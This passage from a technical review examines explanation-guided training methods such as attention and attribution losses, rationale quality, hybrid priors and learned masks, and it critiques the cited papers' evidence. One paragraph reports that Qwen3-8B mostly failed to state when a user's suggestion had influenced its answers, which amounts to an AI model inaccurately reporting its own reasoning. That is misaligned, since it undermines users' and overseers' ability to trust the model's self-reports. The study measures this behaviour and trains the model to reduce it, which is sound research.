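Joshi and colleagues hoped that guidance would make models follow human reasoning when solving the task. Higher accuracy alone can't confirm this, because random guides also raised accuracy in visual question answering.

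### Guided and non-guided techniques

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether guided classifiers rely more on the marked words. Earlier studies had mostly looked at maps from the guided technique, the attribution technique that the explanation loss acts on. Those maps will resemble the rationales if training succeeds at all. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also computed maps with non-guided techniques, which played no part in training. These maps should change too if the model's reliance has changed.

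They used the same kind of model and the same loss as Joshi and colleagues, with 6,920 SST reviews for training and 15 runs per version. For test data from other sources, they used Movies, Yelp, Amazon and IMDB, another set of film reviews. Of these, only Movies had human rationales, so they made rationales for 50 short Yelp reviews by correcting a language model's first draft by hand.

Top-layer attention is a local technique because it describes a single layer. The other five techniques Ferreira and colleagues used are global, meaning that they follow information through the whole network. Input × gradient and attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers, were fast enough to guide training. The other three, ALTI and two versions of DecompX, also take account of the numbers that attention passes along. They were too slow for training and served only as checks, but they did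 best when the researchers tested faithfulness by removing words.

For example, suppose that most reviews of Pixar films in the training data are positive, and that a person marked "wonderful" in one of them but not "Pixar". In a two-layer network, the summary token's last-layer attention is 0.9 on the position of "wonderful" and 0.1 on that of "Pixar", which closely matches the person's marking. But in the first layer, the position of "wonderful" drew 0.8 of its update from "Pixar" and 0.2 from itself, so by the last layer it mostly carries information about the studio.

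Rollout takes the first layer into account. Each position also keeps a copy of its own numbers from layer to layer, so rollout gives half the weight to the position itself and half to the attention. The "wonderful" position then consists of 0.6 "wonderful" and 0.4 "Pixar". In the last layer, the summary token keeps 0.5 for itself and takes 0.45 from the "wonderful" position and 0.05 from the "Pixar" position. If the other positions drew only on themselves in the first layer, the totals are

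wonderful: 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27

Pixar: 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.23

Last-layer attention gives "wonderful" nine times the weight of "Pixar", but attention rollout gives the two words almost equal scores. An explanation loss on rollout would therefore penalise the first layer's attention to "Pixar", while a loss on last-layer attention is already low.

### Lower explanation loss without a change in reliance

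Ferreira and colleagues first trained in the usual way, adding the explanation loss with a weight λ of about 1, chosen by prediction loss. They then forced the explanation loss down. For this they trained a model on the explanation loss alone to find the lowest value it could reach, and used a bound b close to that value in a second objective:

minimise the prediction loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

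Plausibility is the AUC, in per cent, for ranking marked words above unmarked ones, so a random map would score 50. The first three columns below give plausibility on held-out SST reviews. The last two give F1 on the SST test set and average F1 over the four other sources.

| Training | Guided technique | ALTI | DecompX | F1, SST | F1, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | – | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
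| Usual: attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Usual: rollout | 27.9 → 28.7 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Usual: input × gradient | 50.7 → 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Forced: attention | 35.6 → 87.6 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Forced: rollout | 27.9 → 89.1 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
| Forced: input × gradient | 50.7 → 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

With the usual training, guiding attention raised the plausibility of the attention map from 35.6 to 78.6. Plausibility barely changed when measured with DecompX and rose by 5.5 points with ALTI. Attention became more plausible only at the top of the model. The model had lowered its explanation loss while relying on mostly the same words, yet this version had the highest average F1 on new sources.

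Guiding rollout or input × gradient in the usual way had almost no effect, even on the guided map. Making a global map plausible requires changes throughout the network, which interfere with classification, and λ had been chosen to keep the prediction loss low. When Ferreira and colleagues raised λ as far as 100, the explanation loss fell to its minimum but the prediction loss rose, more steeply for rollout than for attention.

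The effect of forcing the explanation loss down depended on which map was guided. With attention, the guided map improved further, but the DecompX score still didn't change. With rollout, every technique indicated that the model now relied more on the marked words, with the DecompX score rising from 57.5 to 81.3. However, F1 fell by 3.3 points on SST and by 2.0 on the other sources. With input × gradient, F1 fell by 2.8 points on SST and by 8.1 on the other sources, and on Movies it varied by 15 points between runs.

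So the models with better accuracy on new sources did not rely noticeably more on plausible words, and the models that relied more on them were less accurate. Plausibility also did not predict which individual runs would do well on new sources. The gains were smaller than Joshi and colleagues had reported. Guided attention raised F1 on Movies from 91.0 to 93.1, a difference of only about 1.6 standard errors with 15 runs each. Ferreira and colleagues observe that guidance mainly reduced the number of runs that generalised badly.

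The results are weaker evidence that relying on rationales is itself harmful. The forced models were also worse on SST, and with rollout the loss was larger there than on new sources, so the strict bound may have made them poorer classifiers in general. The change in reliance also carried over only partly to the long reviews in Movies, where the forced rollout model's own map reached a plausibility of 62.8, compared with 89.1 on SST. The study covers only one task and one pretrained model.

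### What a rationale leaves out

Relying on plausible words could still reduce accuracy if the rationales omit useful evidence. In "the plot drags but the cast is wonderful", the unmarked "but" shows which half of the sentence gives the overall verdict, yet the explanation loss penalises attention to it. The loss also pushes the model to attend equally to "the" and "wonderful", since both are marked. Joshi and colleagues suspect that strict losses of this kind make a model overconfident about which words matter in unfamiliar text. They also suggest that rationales for individual SST reviews contain knowledge specific to that dataset.

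The SST rationales are only a rough record of human judgment, because people rated the sentiment of phrases and a later procedure converted the ratings into marked words. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) report in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that these marks cover 46% of the words in a review, compared with 19% in HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset.

Several annotators marked each HateXplain post, so Kamp and colleagues could compare a strict guide of words that everyone marked with a broad guide of words that anyone marked. All four models they tested kept more of their confidence in the right label when shown only the words in the broad guide than when shown only those in the strict one, and training on the broad guide mostly gave better results. Some of the disputed words evidently carried information that the strict guide left out. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) retests two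 rationale losses for hate speech with "soft" rationales, which keep the disagreement between annotators instead of reducing it to a yes or no for each word.

Some labels have no rationale. An inoffensive post, for example, has no offensive words to mark. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) therefore applies its attention loss only to offensive and hateful posts, which leaves the model without attention guidance on inoffensive posts that it might wrongly flag.

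Kamp and colleagues also measured how often an attention loss helps. They tested four models on 14 versions of six tasks, and the loss raised average F1 in 27 of the 56 cases. The best evidence for the loss came from BERT, an older transformer, on recognising arguments, where F1 rose by 14% on topics absent from training and by 1% on familiar ones. The two models that process text strictly from left to right did not benefit on this task. Each result is an average of only three runs. The study also used attention in the last layer, the technique that changed reliance least in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments.

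### Hybrid attribution priors

Human rationales are expensive, so some researchers generate guides automatically. *X-MuTeST* (2026) trains a hate-speech classifier on human rationales, then replaces them with targets from its own explanation method. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains a compact model, RoBERTa-base, to sort requests to a digital assistant or a bank by intent. Its guides, which it calls attribution priors, use no human rationales.

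When the perturbation method LIME is applied to a large language model, it picks out words that fit the right label but may fit a similar label equally well. "Set" and "alarm" both suit a request to set an alarm, but "alarm" also suits a request to check one. A compact model trained to rely on words like "alarm" may confuse the two intents even more.

The proposed remedy, the class-aware attribution prior (CAP), gives the large model the full list of possible labels, so that its answer depends on what separates them. The steps are:

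1. Make 100 copies of a sentence, each with different words masked. Record each copy as a list m of ones (word kept) and zeros (word masked).
2. Ask Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the probability p of the correct label for each copy, and convert it to a score z = −1/log p.
3. Find the word scores α that best predict z, with a ridge penalty to keep them small:

minimise Σᵢ ( zᵢ − α · mᵢ )² + 0.1 × ‖α‖²

The conversion in step 2 stretches the upper end of the scale. A probability of 0.1 gives a score of 0.43, 0.5 gives 1.44 and 0.9 gives 9.49. Copies to which the large model assigns a probability near 1 therefore dominate the fit.

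The hybrid prior merges three maps: CAP, LIME on the same large model, and integrated gradients from a RoBERTa model already trained on the task. It takes either the mean or the maximum of the three scores for each word. A new RoBERTa model then trains on

total loss = prediction loss + β × ‖ prior − model's integrated gradients ‖²

with β = 1. The table gives accuracy after training on five examples per intent, on three datasets with 64, 77 and 150 intents.

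| Prior | HWU64 | Banking77 | Clinc150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 74.0% | 88.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 77.0% | 79.1% | 89.6% |
| LIME | 77.1% | 78.5% | 89.2% |
| CAP | 76.6% | 78.8% | 89.2% |
| Hybrid | 79.1% | 78.6% | 89.7% |

All the priors helped, but the hybrid was clearly ahead only on HWU64. Even there, its lead depended on how the maps were merged, with the maximum giving 79.1% accuracy and the mean 77.4%, hardly better than LIME alone. With the full training data for Banking77, the hybrid raised accuracy from 92.6% to 93.5%.

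The integrated-gradients prior comes from a model of the same type trained on the same examples, so it contains no outside knowledge. It still gave the highest accuracy on Banking77. Much of the benefit may therefore come from regularisation, as it did for HINT and SCR, but the study did not test this with a random prior. It also did not report the spread between runs or use data from another domain.

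It does test robustness to misleading keywords. In that test, the hybrid raised accuracy on Banking77 from 70.3% to 85.0% after full training. But the test takes its keywords from CAP's own scores, which favours models trained on CAP. GPT-4o wrote the test sentences using two prompts, one of which was to swap keywords so that the text falls into the other class. The original label may therefore be wrong for some of those sentences.

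### Attention losses for large language models

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, applied an attention loss to language models with up to 8 billion parameters. An assistant model, following a few examples written by people, lists which words in a problem determine each word of the answer. In a sum about eagles, for instance, the total depends on the numbers of each species. Let C be the average attention to those determining words, taken over all layers, and N the average attention to the rest. The explanation loss for each word of the answer is

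max( 0, α − C/N )

which is zero once the ratio reaches α. The loss thus sets a minimum and does not prescribe a whole map. In the mathematics tests, Han and colleagues varied α from 0.05 to 0.3 for one model, and accuracy rose gradually with it. On a synthetic task, pushing attention too far towards the determining words made performance worse.

In that task, the model predicts a person's cancer risk from a list of attributes. Weight is a real cause of cancer in this artificial world, and clothing size always matches weight in the training data but not in the out-of-distribution test. With a medium amount of training data, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.5% on that test after ordinary fine-tuning and 90.5% with the attention loss. This is by far the largest gain for that model, mainly because ordinary fine-tuning did unusually badly there. The attention loss raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.0% with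 half as much data, and from 88.3% to 89.3% with the largest training set. On real tests of mathematics and reasoning, the average gain for the same model was 1.1 points. All these comparisons are with ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the choice of words mattered.

*Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. Developers often train models that read images and text by rewarding answers that a program can check, but a correct answer may be a lucky guess. The method adds a loss, with a weight of 0.001, that compares the model's attention to the image with boxes around the relevant evidence. The loss applies only when the answer is correct, because attention during a wrong answer may not be worth reinforcing. Across three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, average scores on 11 benchmarks were 2.5 to 3.1 points higher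 than with the same reinforcement learning without the loss.

The loss acts on attention in one layer, about two-thirds of the way up the network, so it is a local technique in Ferreira and colleagues' sense. It also compares only how attention is distributed within the image, not how it is split between image and text. A model could therefore minimize the loss fully while taking the answer mostly from the wording of the question. The scores did improve, but better-aligned attention is weak evidence of why.

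*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) suggests, as future work, a different use of attribution in training, which is to use attribution scores to decide which tokens (words or parts of words) should count most when a model learns from preferred and rejected answers. The paper reports that when a language model prefers a wrong word, masking about two of the highest-scoring input tokens is enough on average to change the choice.

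*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains a model to state whether a user's suggestion influenced its answer, with no loss on an attribution map. The labels come from the model's behaviour, measured with four counterfactual answers to each question. Before training, Qwen3-8B reported no influence for 97 to 98% of the suggestions that had influenced it. After training, the statements reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86. Because the labels record what the model used, not what people think it should use, this training can make its reports more faithful without making it rely on better evidence.

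## How coarse and how few the guide maps can be

Outlining every object in a photograph takes much longer than marking a few words in a review, so a developer may prefer to draw boxes or annotate only some of the images. Experiments with both approaches suggest that guide maps can be few and coarse and still work, as long as they cover the evidence the model needs.

### Two losses for a loose box

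Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared explanation losses on the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, which often show several kinds of object at once. Their guide M is 1 inside the boxes around a class's objects and 0 elsewhere. Write A⁺ for the attribution map with its negative values set to zero, and Â⁺ for the same map divided by its largest value. For an image of H × W pixels, the two main losses are

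L1 loss = (1/HW) × Σ | M − Â⁺ |

energy loss = − Σ M A⁺ / Σ A⁺

The energy loss is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the boxes, with a minus sign so that training increases it.

Suppose an image has 100 cells, a bird covers 10 of them and the box around it covers 20. A map that is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere has an energy loss of −1, the lowest possible. Its L1 loss is 0.10, because the box contains 10 background cells without attribution. If the box grows to 40 cells, the energy loss stays at −1, but the L1 loss rises to 0.30, and the network can lower it only by giving weight to the background in the box. A misplaced box does affect the energy loss. If the box covers only half the bird, the same map has an energy loss of −0.5, and the network can lower it by ignoring the half outside the box.

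Rao and colleagues also tested a cross-entropy loss that only rewards attribution inside the box, and a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty that only penalizes attribution outside it. They computed maps with input × gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and B-cos, a type of network whose design lets researchers calculate exactly how much each pixel contributes to a class score. They applied the losses at the input, the final convolutional layer and three layers in between.

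For each combination they tried three values of λ and kept every model that no other model beat on all three of F1, energy score (the share of attribution inside the boxes) and overlap with the boxes. The energy loss gave the best trade-off between energy score and F1, and the L1 loss gave the best between overlap and F1. This is unsurprising, since each measure is close to the loss that did best on it. A more independent comparison used the exact object outlines available for some of the VOC test images. Of the attribution inside the boxes, a larger share fell on the object itself after training with the energy loss than with the L1 loss.

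Better maps usually came with a lower F1. The test photographs resemble the training photographs, so an object's usual surroundings still help to identify it. There were exceptions, such as a network guided with integrated gradients that gained 7.2 points in energy score and 1.4 in F1.

### Twenty-five boxes

With boxes on only 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs), the energy score rose by up to 23.0 points while F1 fell by 0.3. Overlap rose by at most 1.4 points, with a 2.5-point drop in F1. Boxes on 10% of the images worked nearly as well as boxes on all of them. Rao and colleagues raised λ when they used fewer boxes, to keep the explanation loss at a similar strength relative to the prediction loss.

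They also enlarged the training boxes by 10, 25 and 50% and scored the resulting maps against the original boxes. Models trained with the energy loss did about as well as before, while the L1 loss gave worse maps as the boxes grew, as the bird example would suggest.

These results show that training with a few loose boxes can shift a network's attribution maps on new images, though the energy loss trains the energy score directly. We would need a different test to find out whether the network's answers improve when the surroundings change.

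### Waterbirds-100

Waterbirds is an artificially constructed image dataset of landbirds and waterbirds on land and water backgrounds. In Waterbirds-100, a version from *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022), the background matches the bird in 100% of the training images. In the test set, half of the images of each kind of bird have a mismatched background.

Rao and colleagues used boxes on a random 1% of the training images. They trained some networks to identify the bird, with the inside of the box as the guide, and others to identify the background, with everything outside the box as the guide. To decide when to stop training, they used images with the same perfect correlation as the training set, so information about the test did not influence that decision.

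The two tasks have identical training labels, because every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water. Only the guide indicates which task the network should learn, so the experiment is a good check on whether the guide's content matters. For networks trained with the energy loss, the table gives the percentage of mismatched test images classified according to the bird. A bird guide should raise this figure and a background guide should lower it.

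| Network and guided layer | Test images | No guide | Bird guide | Background guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | Landbirds on water | 37.2 | 40.4 | 29.8 |
| B-cos, input | Waterbirds on land | 43.4 | 56.1 | 37.2 |
| Standard, final | Landbirds on water | 39.6 | 56.1 | 40.6 |
| Standard, final | Waterbirds on land | 53.7 | 60.7 | 43.5 |
| Standard, input | Landbirds on water | 39.6 | 42.4 | 49.3 |
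| Standard, input | Waterbirds on land | 53.7 | 47.9 | 47.6 |

In the B-cos network, the two guides moved the answers in opposite directions for both groups, so regularisation alone can't explain the change. Guiding the standard network at its final layer also produced different results for the two guides, about 16 points apart in one group and 17 in the other.

Guiding the standard network at the input failed. The background guide made the network rely more on the bird when classifying landbirds on water, and overall accuracy on the background task fell from 78.1% to 75.1%. Rao and colleagues also found input-level maps of standard networks hard to improve on VOC and COCO, which they attributed to noise in the maps. Bassi and colleagues likewise describe gradients in deep networks as noisy.

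Many errors remained even where guidance worked. The standard network guided at its final layer had the best overall accuracy on the bird task, 78.1%, but still misclassified 44% of the landbirds on water. For the B-cos network, Rao and colleagues highlight waterbirds on land as the worst group, where guidance raised accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1%. But accuracy on landbirds on water was lower both before and after guidance, and rose only 3.2 points. Because the test set has more than three times as many landbirds on water as waterbirds on land, overall accuracy rose only from 68.7% to 71.2%.

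### When the box includes the shortcut

In *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, Lee, Payani and Chau (2024) retested box guidance on the original Waterbirds, in which 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against a mismatched background. With boxes for every image, accuracy on the worst group rose from 28.4% to 66.4%. This gain is larger than the one Rao and colleagues found, but the results are compatible because this network had more boxes and some training images with mismatched backgrounds.

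The same method barely helped on a set of portraits called Biased CelebA. The task is to recognise a smile, and in 99% of the training images the smiling people have black hair and the others are blond. Boxes around the eyes and mouth raised accuracy on the worst group from 32.6% to 33.3%. Lee and colleagues explain that such a box also includes the nose and cheeks, where hair often appears. The energy loss allows any attribution inside the box, so it cannot discourage the model from using that hair.

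The box is probably not the whole explanation. Masks that covered only the eyes and mouth gave 42.2% with the penalty of Ross and colleagues and 41.3% with ActDiff. Just training the network for longer gave 37.8%, with a spread of nearly 10 points between runs. GradMask did far worse than no guidance, at 8.4%. Lee and colleagues suggest that it changed the rest of the face so much that the network could hardly recognise a face.

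Their own guide contains no drawn region. Two people look at each image with the network's Grad-CAM map on top and answer a question such as "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" If both say yes, the map becomes a target for further training. If both say no, the loss penalises attribution where the map was high. With M for the old map and M′ for the new one, both scaled to a maximum of 1, the explanation losses are

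for yes: Σ M′ (1 − M)

for no: Σ M′ M

Worst-group accuracy reached 72.3% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on Biased CelebA. With answers for only 500 of the Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy on that dataset was still 69.7%.

The yes answers improved accuracy more than the no answers did. Accuracy on Waterbirds was 67.4% without the no answers and 46.6% without the yes answers. A no answer rules out one region but doesn't show where the bird is. The method therefore depends on the original network producing at least some good maps, and it might do poorly with a network that has learned only the shortcut.

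### Treating human outlines as noisy

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *RES*, assume that people draw masks badly. An annotator may cut off the edges of a flower, or outline two flowers and leave out a third because two are enough to make the point. In both cases, ordinary losses train the model to ignore part of the evidence.

Annotators in this method can mark pixels as relevant (H = 1) or irrelevant (H = −1), and every pixel they leave unmarked has H = 0. Let M be the network's attribution map, and let B be a version of it that is 1 where M reaches a threshold and −1 elsewhere. The explanation loss, computed over marked pixels only, is

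max( 0, ‖ B − H ‖ − α ) + distance( M, softened mask )

Leaving out the unmarked pixels handles regions missing from the guide map. If nobody marked the third flower, the network can still use it when that helps predict the label. The tolerance α allows some disagreement before the first term counts.

The softened mask allows for imprecise edges. The simpler version is a blurred copy of the drawing. For a row of pixels marked 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, blurring with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ gives 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0. The loss then requires less attribution at the edge of the marked area than in the middle. In the other version, a few convolutional layers learn to soften the mask during training. Since B jumps at the threshold, the training algorithm replaces it with a smooth curve.

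Gao and colleagues tested the method on telling photographs of men from those of women and natural scenes from urban ones, with only 100 training images for each task. All methods used Grad-CAM on the same 50-layer network. The table gives averages over five runs, and overlap measures how well the maps match human masks of the test images.

| Explanation loss | People: accuracy | People: overlap | Scenes: accuracy | Scenes: overlap |
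|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 13.7% | 93.4% | 38.6% |
| L1 | 70.0% | 16.7% | 95.0% | 39.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 69.3% | 17.6% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| RES, blurred mask | 71.3% | 23.0% | 95.9% | 46.0% |
| RES, learned softening | 70.4% | 23.6% | 95.5% | 44.6% |

RES improved the maps much more than the other losses did, but its lead in accuracy was only about a point. The lead was larger with only 10 or 20 training images of people, where the L1 and cross-entropy losses gave lower accuracy than training without guidance, while RES still gave higher accuracy. Rao and colleagues' 25 boxes are a different case, because their network also learned from the labels of some 2,500 images. The network in the RES comparison had only 10 or 20 images in total, so errors in a few masks could do more damage.

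The comparison doesn't show which part of RES was responsible. The tolerance seems to matter least, since accuracy stayed above the baseline for every α from 0 to 0.3. Gao and colleagues split their images at random, so they didn't test domain shift. They also didn't compare the real masks with random ones. Their bound on generalisation error has no term for the quality of the masks, and adding an explanation loss makes the bound looser.

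RES may also be too slow for larger datasets. Lee and colleagues tried it on their datasets and stopped after three hours, before it had finished the first of 2,205 training steps for Biased CelebA.

### Incomplete masks and arbitrary masks

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* directly tests errors in the guide, using images of digits with a grey decoy square. Its masks mark what the network should ignore. An incomplete mask covers only part of the square, so it leaves the whole digit available as evidence. An arbitrary mask may cover the digit instead. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a network without guidance.

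| Method | Correct mask | Incomplete mask | Arbitrary mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 |
| Penalty on influence functions | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 |
| Altered copies of the images | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 |

The gradient penalty worked almost as well with incomplete masks, although the unmarked part of the decoy square has the same brightness as the rest and still reveals the digit. Incomplete masks reduced the benefit of adding altered copies of the images much more, because each copy still contained part of the decoy. The gradient penalty also needed only a few dozen masks.

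With arbitrary masks, most methods lost nearly all their benefit. Only the penalty on influence functions, which uses second derivatives, did severe damage, lowering accuracy by 37.3 points on a version with pictures of clothing. CDEP, however, gained as much from arbitrary masks as from correct ones, so its success on these digits is weak evidence that the content of the mask mattered.

The harm an error does therefore depends less on its size than on which features the network can still use. A box that is too large, or a penalty mask that is too small, still lets the network use the right features, so it does little harm unless the shortcut also remains available, as with the hair in the portraits. A guide that excludes the right features can leave the network with only the shortcut, as the mistaken mask nearly did in the two-feature example. Hong and colleagues warn that ready-made segmentations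 can cause the same kind of harm when they pick out the wrong region.

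## Ready-made segmentations compared with learned masks

Hong and colleagues' method, ALIGN, trains a small mask network alongside the classifier. They compared the learned masks with those from a ready-made segmentation model, the Segment Anything Model (SAM). On all eight of their datasets, training with the learned masks gave higher accuracy than training with SAM's. There is much less evidence that either kind of mask is better than no guide.

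### VLCS and Terra Incognita

The eight datasets come from two benchmarks that divide their images into domains, so that researchers can train a network on some domains and test it on others. VLCS combines four collections of photographs (VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09) and has five classes, such as bird and car. Terra Incognita has ten classes and shows animals photographed by automatic cameras at four locations. *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2024) lists 10,729 images for VLCS and 24,788 for Terra Incognita. Hong and colleagues apparently swapped the two figures, giving about 25,000 for VLCS and 11,000 for Terra Incognita.

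The camera images come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). Each camera stays in one place, so the background hardly changes, and is triggered by heat or motion. The animals may be small, blurred or half hidden. In the original experiments on 20 locations, a network misclassified 19% of images from familiar locations and 41% from new ones. Cropping each image to a box around the animal reduced these errors to 8% and 20%. Even with an ideal box guide, the error might therefore remain more than twice as high at new locations as at familiar ones.

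Researchers normally train on all domains but one and test on the one left out. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used this setup to compare eight specialised methods with ordinary training. On average over seven benchmarks, none beat ordinary training by more than one point, so small gains on these benchmarks need careful checking.

### How the masker and the classifier train

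ALIGN's second network, the masker, gives every pixel of an image x a value M between 0 and 1. Write f for the classifier's probability for the correct class. The masker compares the classifier's confidence on the region it keeps with its confidence on the rest:

d = f(M ⊙ x) − f((1 − M) ⊙ x)

masker loss = (1 − d)² + λ₁ × size of M + λ₂ × roughness of M

The size term is the sum of the mask's values and favours small masks. The roughness term is the average difference between neighbouring pixels and favours smooth masks. Hong and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 1.

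Suppose a bird fills 20% of a photograph. If the mask keeps the whole bird, the classifier gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 for the kept region and 0.2 for the rest, so d is 0.7 and the first term is 0.09. If the mask keeps only the head, which fills 4% of the photograph, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, because the body is still visible in the rest. Then d is 0.2 and the first term is 0.64, so this term favours the whole bird.

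The size term can reverse that preference. Even if it is averaged over the pixels, it adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 for the whole bird and 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 for the head. Ignoring roughness, the totals are 2.09 and 1.04, so the masker does better by leaving out the body. A sum over the pixels would favour small masks even more. In one of the paper's examples, ALIGN's attribution map concentrates on a bird's head and beak.

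The classifier has a loss with three parts:

classifier loss = prediction loss + λ₃ × BCE(Grad-CAM map, M) + λ₄ × mixing loss

Both weights are 0.1 on VLCS and 0.2 on Terra Incognita. The mixing loss follows distributionally robust explanations (DRE), a method from *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023). DRE blends two images of the same class, for example 70% of one and 30% of the other, and requires the blend's attribution map to match the same blend of the two images' maps. A network could meet that requirement by spreading attribution evenly over every image, so Li and colleagues also penalise the total amount of attribution. ALIGN keeps that penalty and adds a loss for misclassifying the blend.

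The classifier learns without masks for the first 200 of 300 training steps, so that the masker doesn't have to learn from an untrained network. The guide has no weight during these steps. In the last 100 steps, the two networks take turns. The masker updates while the classifier stays fixed, and then the classifier updates using the new masks.

The masker has three convolutional blocks, two with 3 × 3 filters and one with 1 × 1 filters. If each block is a single convolution at full resolution, every mask value depends on a 5 × 5 patch of pixels. Such a network could detect colours and textures, but not the outline of a bird.

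### The argument about omitted features

Hong and colleagues support the method with four lemmas. They compare a model that uses the whole image with one that uses the whole object and one that uses only part of the object. The first three lemmas concern changes of background. Their second lemma takes labels y and predictions f between −1 and 1 and assumes that the labels have the same distribution in both domains. It then states that

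change in mean squared error ≤ 4 × | average f in the new domain − average f in the old domain |

This is false as stated. Suppose y is always 0, and the model predicts 0 in the old domain but 1 or −1 with equal probability in the new one. The average prediction is 0 in both domains, so the bound is 0, but the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1.

The proof assumes that the average of f² can change by at most twice as much as the average of f. That holds for a single pair of predictions, since a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) and |a + b| is at most 2. It fails for averages because positive and negative predictions cancel out in the average of f.

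The lemma can be repaired by pairing each image from the old domain with one that has the same object and label but a new background. For each pair, with predictions f and f′,

| (f′ − y)² − (f − y)² | = | f′ − f | × | f′ + f − 2y | ≤ 4 × | f′ − f |

Averaging over the pairs gives a valid bound of four times the average size of the change in prediction. In the counterexample, the bound is 4, above the true change of 1. The pairing requires the same mixture of objects in both domains, which real collections of photographs rarely have.

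The repaired lemma still supports the main idea, because a model that ignores the background makes the same prediction for both images in a pair. However, the lemma limits only how much the error changes. A model that gives the same answer to every image also satisfies this limit perfectly, so the lemma can't show that a small mask is good enough.

The fourth lemma deals with masks that are too small. Let "object" stand for all the object's features and "part" for those the mask keeps. For squared error, the lowest error any model can reach from a set of features is the average variance of y that remains once those features are known. The law of total variance gives

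lowest error from part = lowest error from object + average variance of E[y | object] given part

The last term can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the omitted features would improve the best prediction. In the two-feature example from the start of this report, the lowest possible error was 0.17 with both features and 0.50 with x₁ alone. If both features had belonged to the object, a mask that left out x₂ would have raised that error by 0.33.

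By the same reasoning, a model that can also use the background can do at least as well within the training domain as one restricted to the object. The lemma therefore gives no reason to expect a guided network to beat an unguided one on images from the same source. Any such gain must come from something the lemma leaves out, such as less overfitting.

### Segment Anything masks in the ablation

Hong and colleagues first tested the masks on classifiers that were already trained, blurring everything outside the mask in the test images. On VOC2007, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0% with SAM's masks, but was 85.9% with learned masks. SAM's masks apparently hid parts of the image that the classifier needed. The learned masks avoided this drop in accuracy, but a mask that kept nearly the whole image would too, and the paper does not compare how much of the image each type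 of mask kept.

Four volunteers also compared the two kinds of mask on 100 images from each VLCS collection. They preferred the learned mask 149 times and SAM's 115 times. SAM's masks sometimes covered irrelevant regions, broke into fragments or were almost empty. The paper does not explain how SAM's many regions were turned into a single mask, and the method used could affect all of these results.

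Hong and colleagues tested the masks as guides by training the classifier separately with no guide, SAM's masks, each pixel's brightness, and learned masks. The table gives accuracy on test images from the same domain as the training images.

| Domain | No guide | SAM | Brightness | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.61% | 85.51% | 86.90% | 86.91% |
| LabelMe | 80.31% | 77.66% | 78.79% | 80.23% |
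| Caltech101 | 99.95% | 99.80% | 99.86% | 99.98% |
| SUN09 | 81.76% | 79.70% | 80.13% | 82.54% |
| Location 38 | 77.37% | 80.02% | 78.04% | 83.62% |
| Location 43 | 74.89% | 72.02% | 70.09% | 72.47% |
| Location 46 | 73.95% | 73.06% | 75.92% | 77.27% |
| Location 100 | 88.39% | 89.13% | 89.45% | 90.54% |

SAM's masks gave lower accuracy than training without a guide on all four VLCS collections. On Terra Incognita, they raised accuracy at two locations and lowered it at two. The paper nevertheless says that external masks improve on training without a guide. SAM's masks improved accuracy on two of the eight datasets and AUC on four.

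Brightness contains no information about the task, yet as a guide it beat SAM's masks on all four VLCS collections. On VOC2007 it came within 0.01 points of the learned masks, so their gain there isn't evidence that they found the right regions. The evidence for learned masks is stronger on Terra Incognita, where they beat brightness by 1 to 6 points at every location, though at location 43 they still did worse than no guide.

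The no-guide row matches the paper's DRE results exactly on all eight datasets. Switching off the guide leaves a loss much like DRE's, but the original DRE has no term for classifying the blend, and it combines images from different domains. If the row reuses the DRE results, it doesn't isolate the effect of the guide.

Hong and colleagues don't report results for a random guide or the spread between runs. The VLCS collections average about 2,700 images, and a fifth of each is set aside for testing. With about 540 test images, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Comparing networks on the same images removes some of that uncertainty, but differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

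### Results on unfamiliar domains

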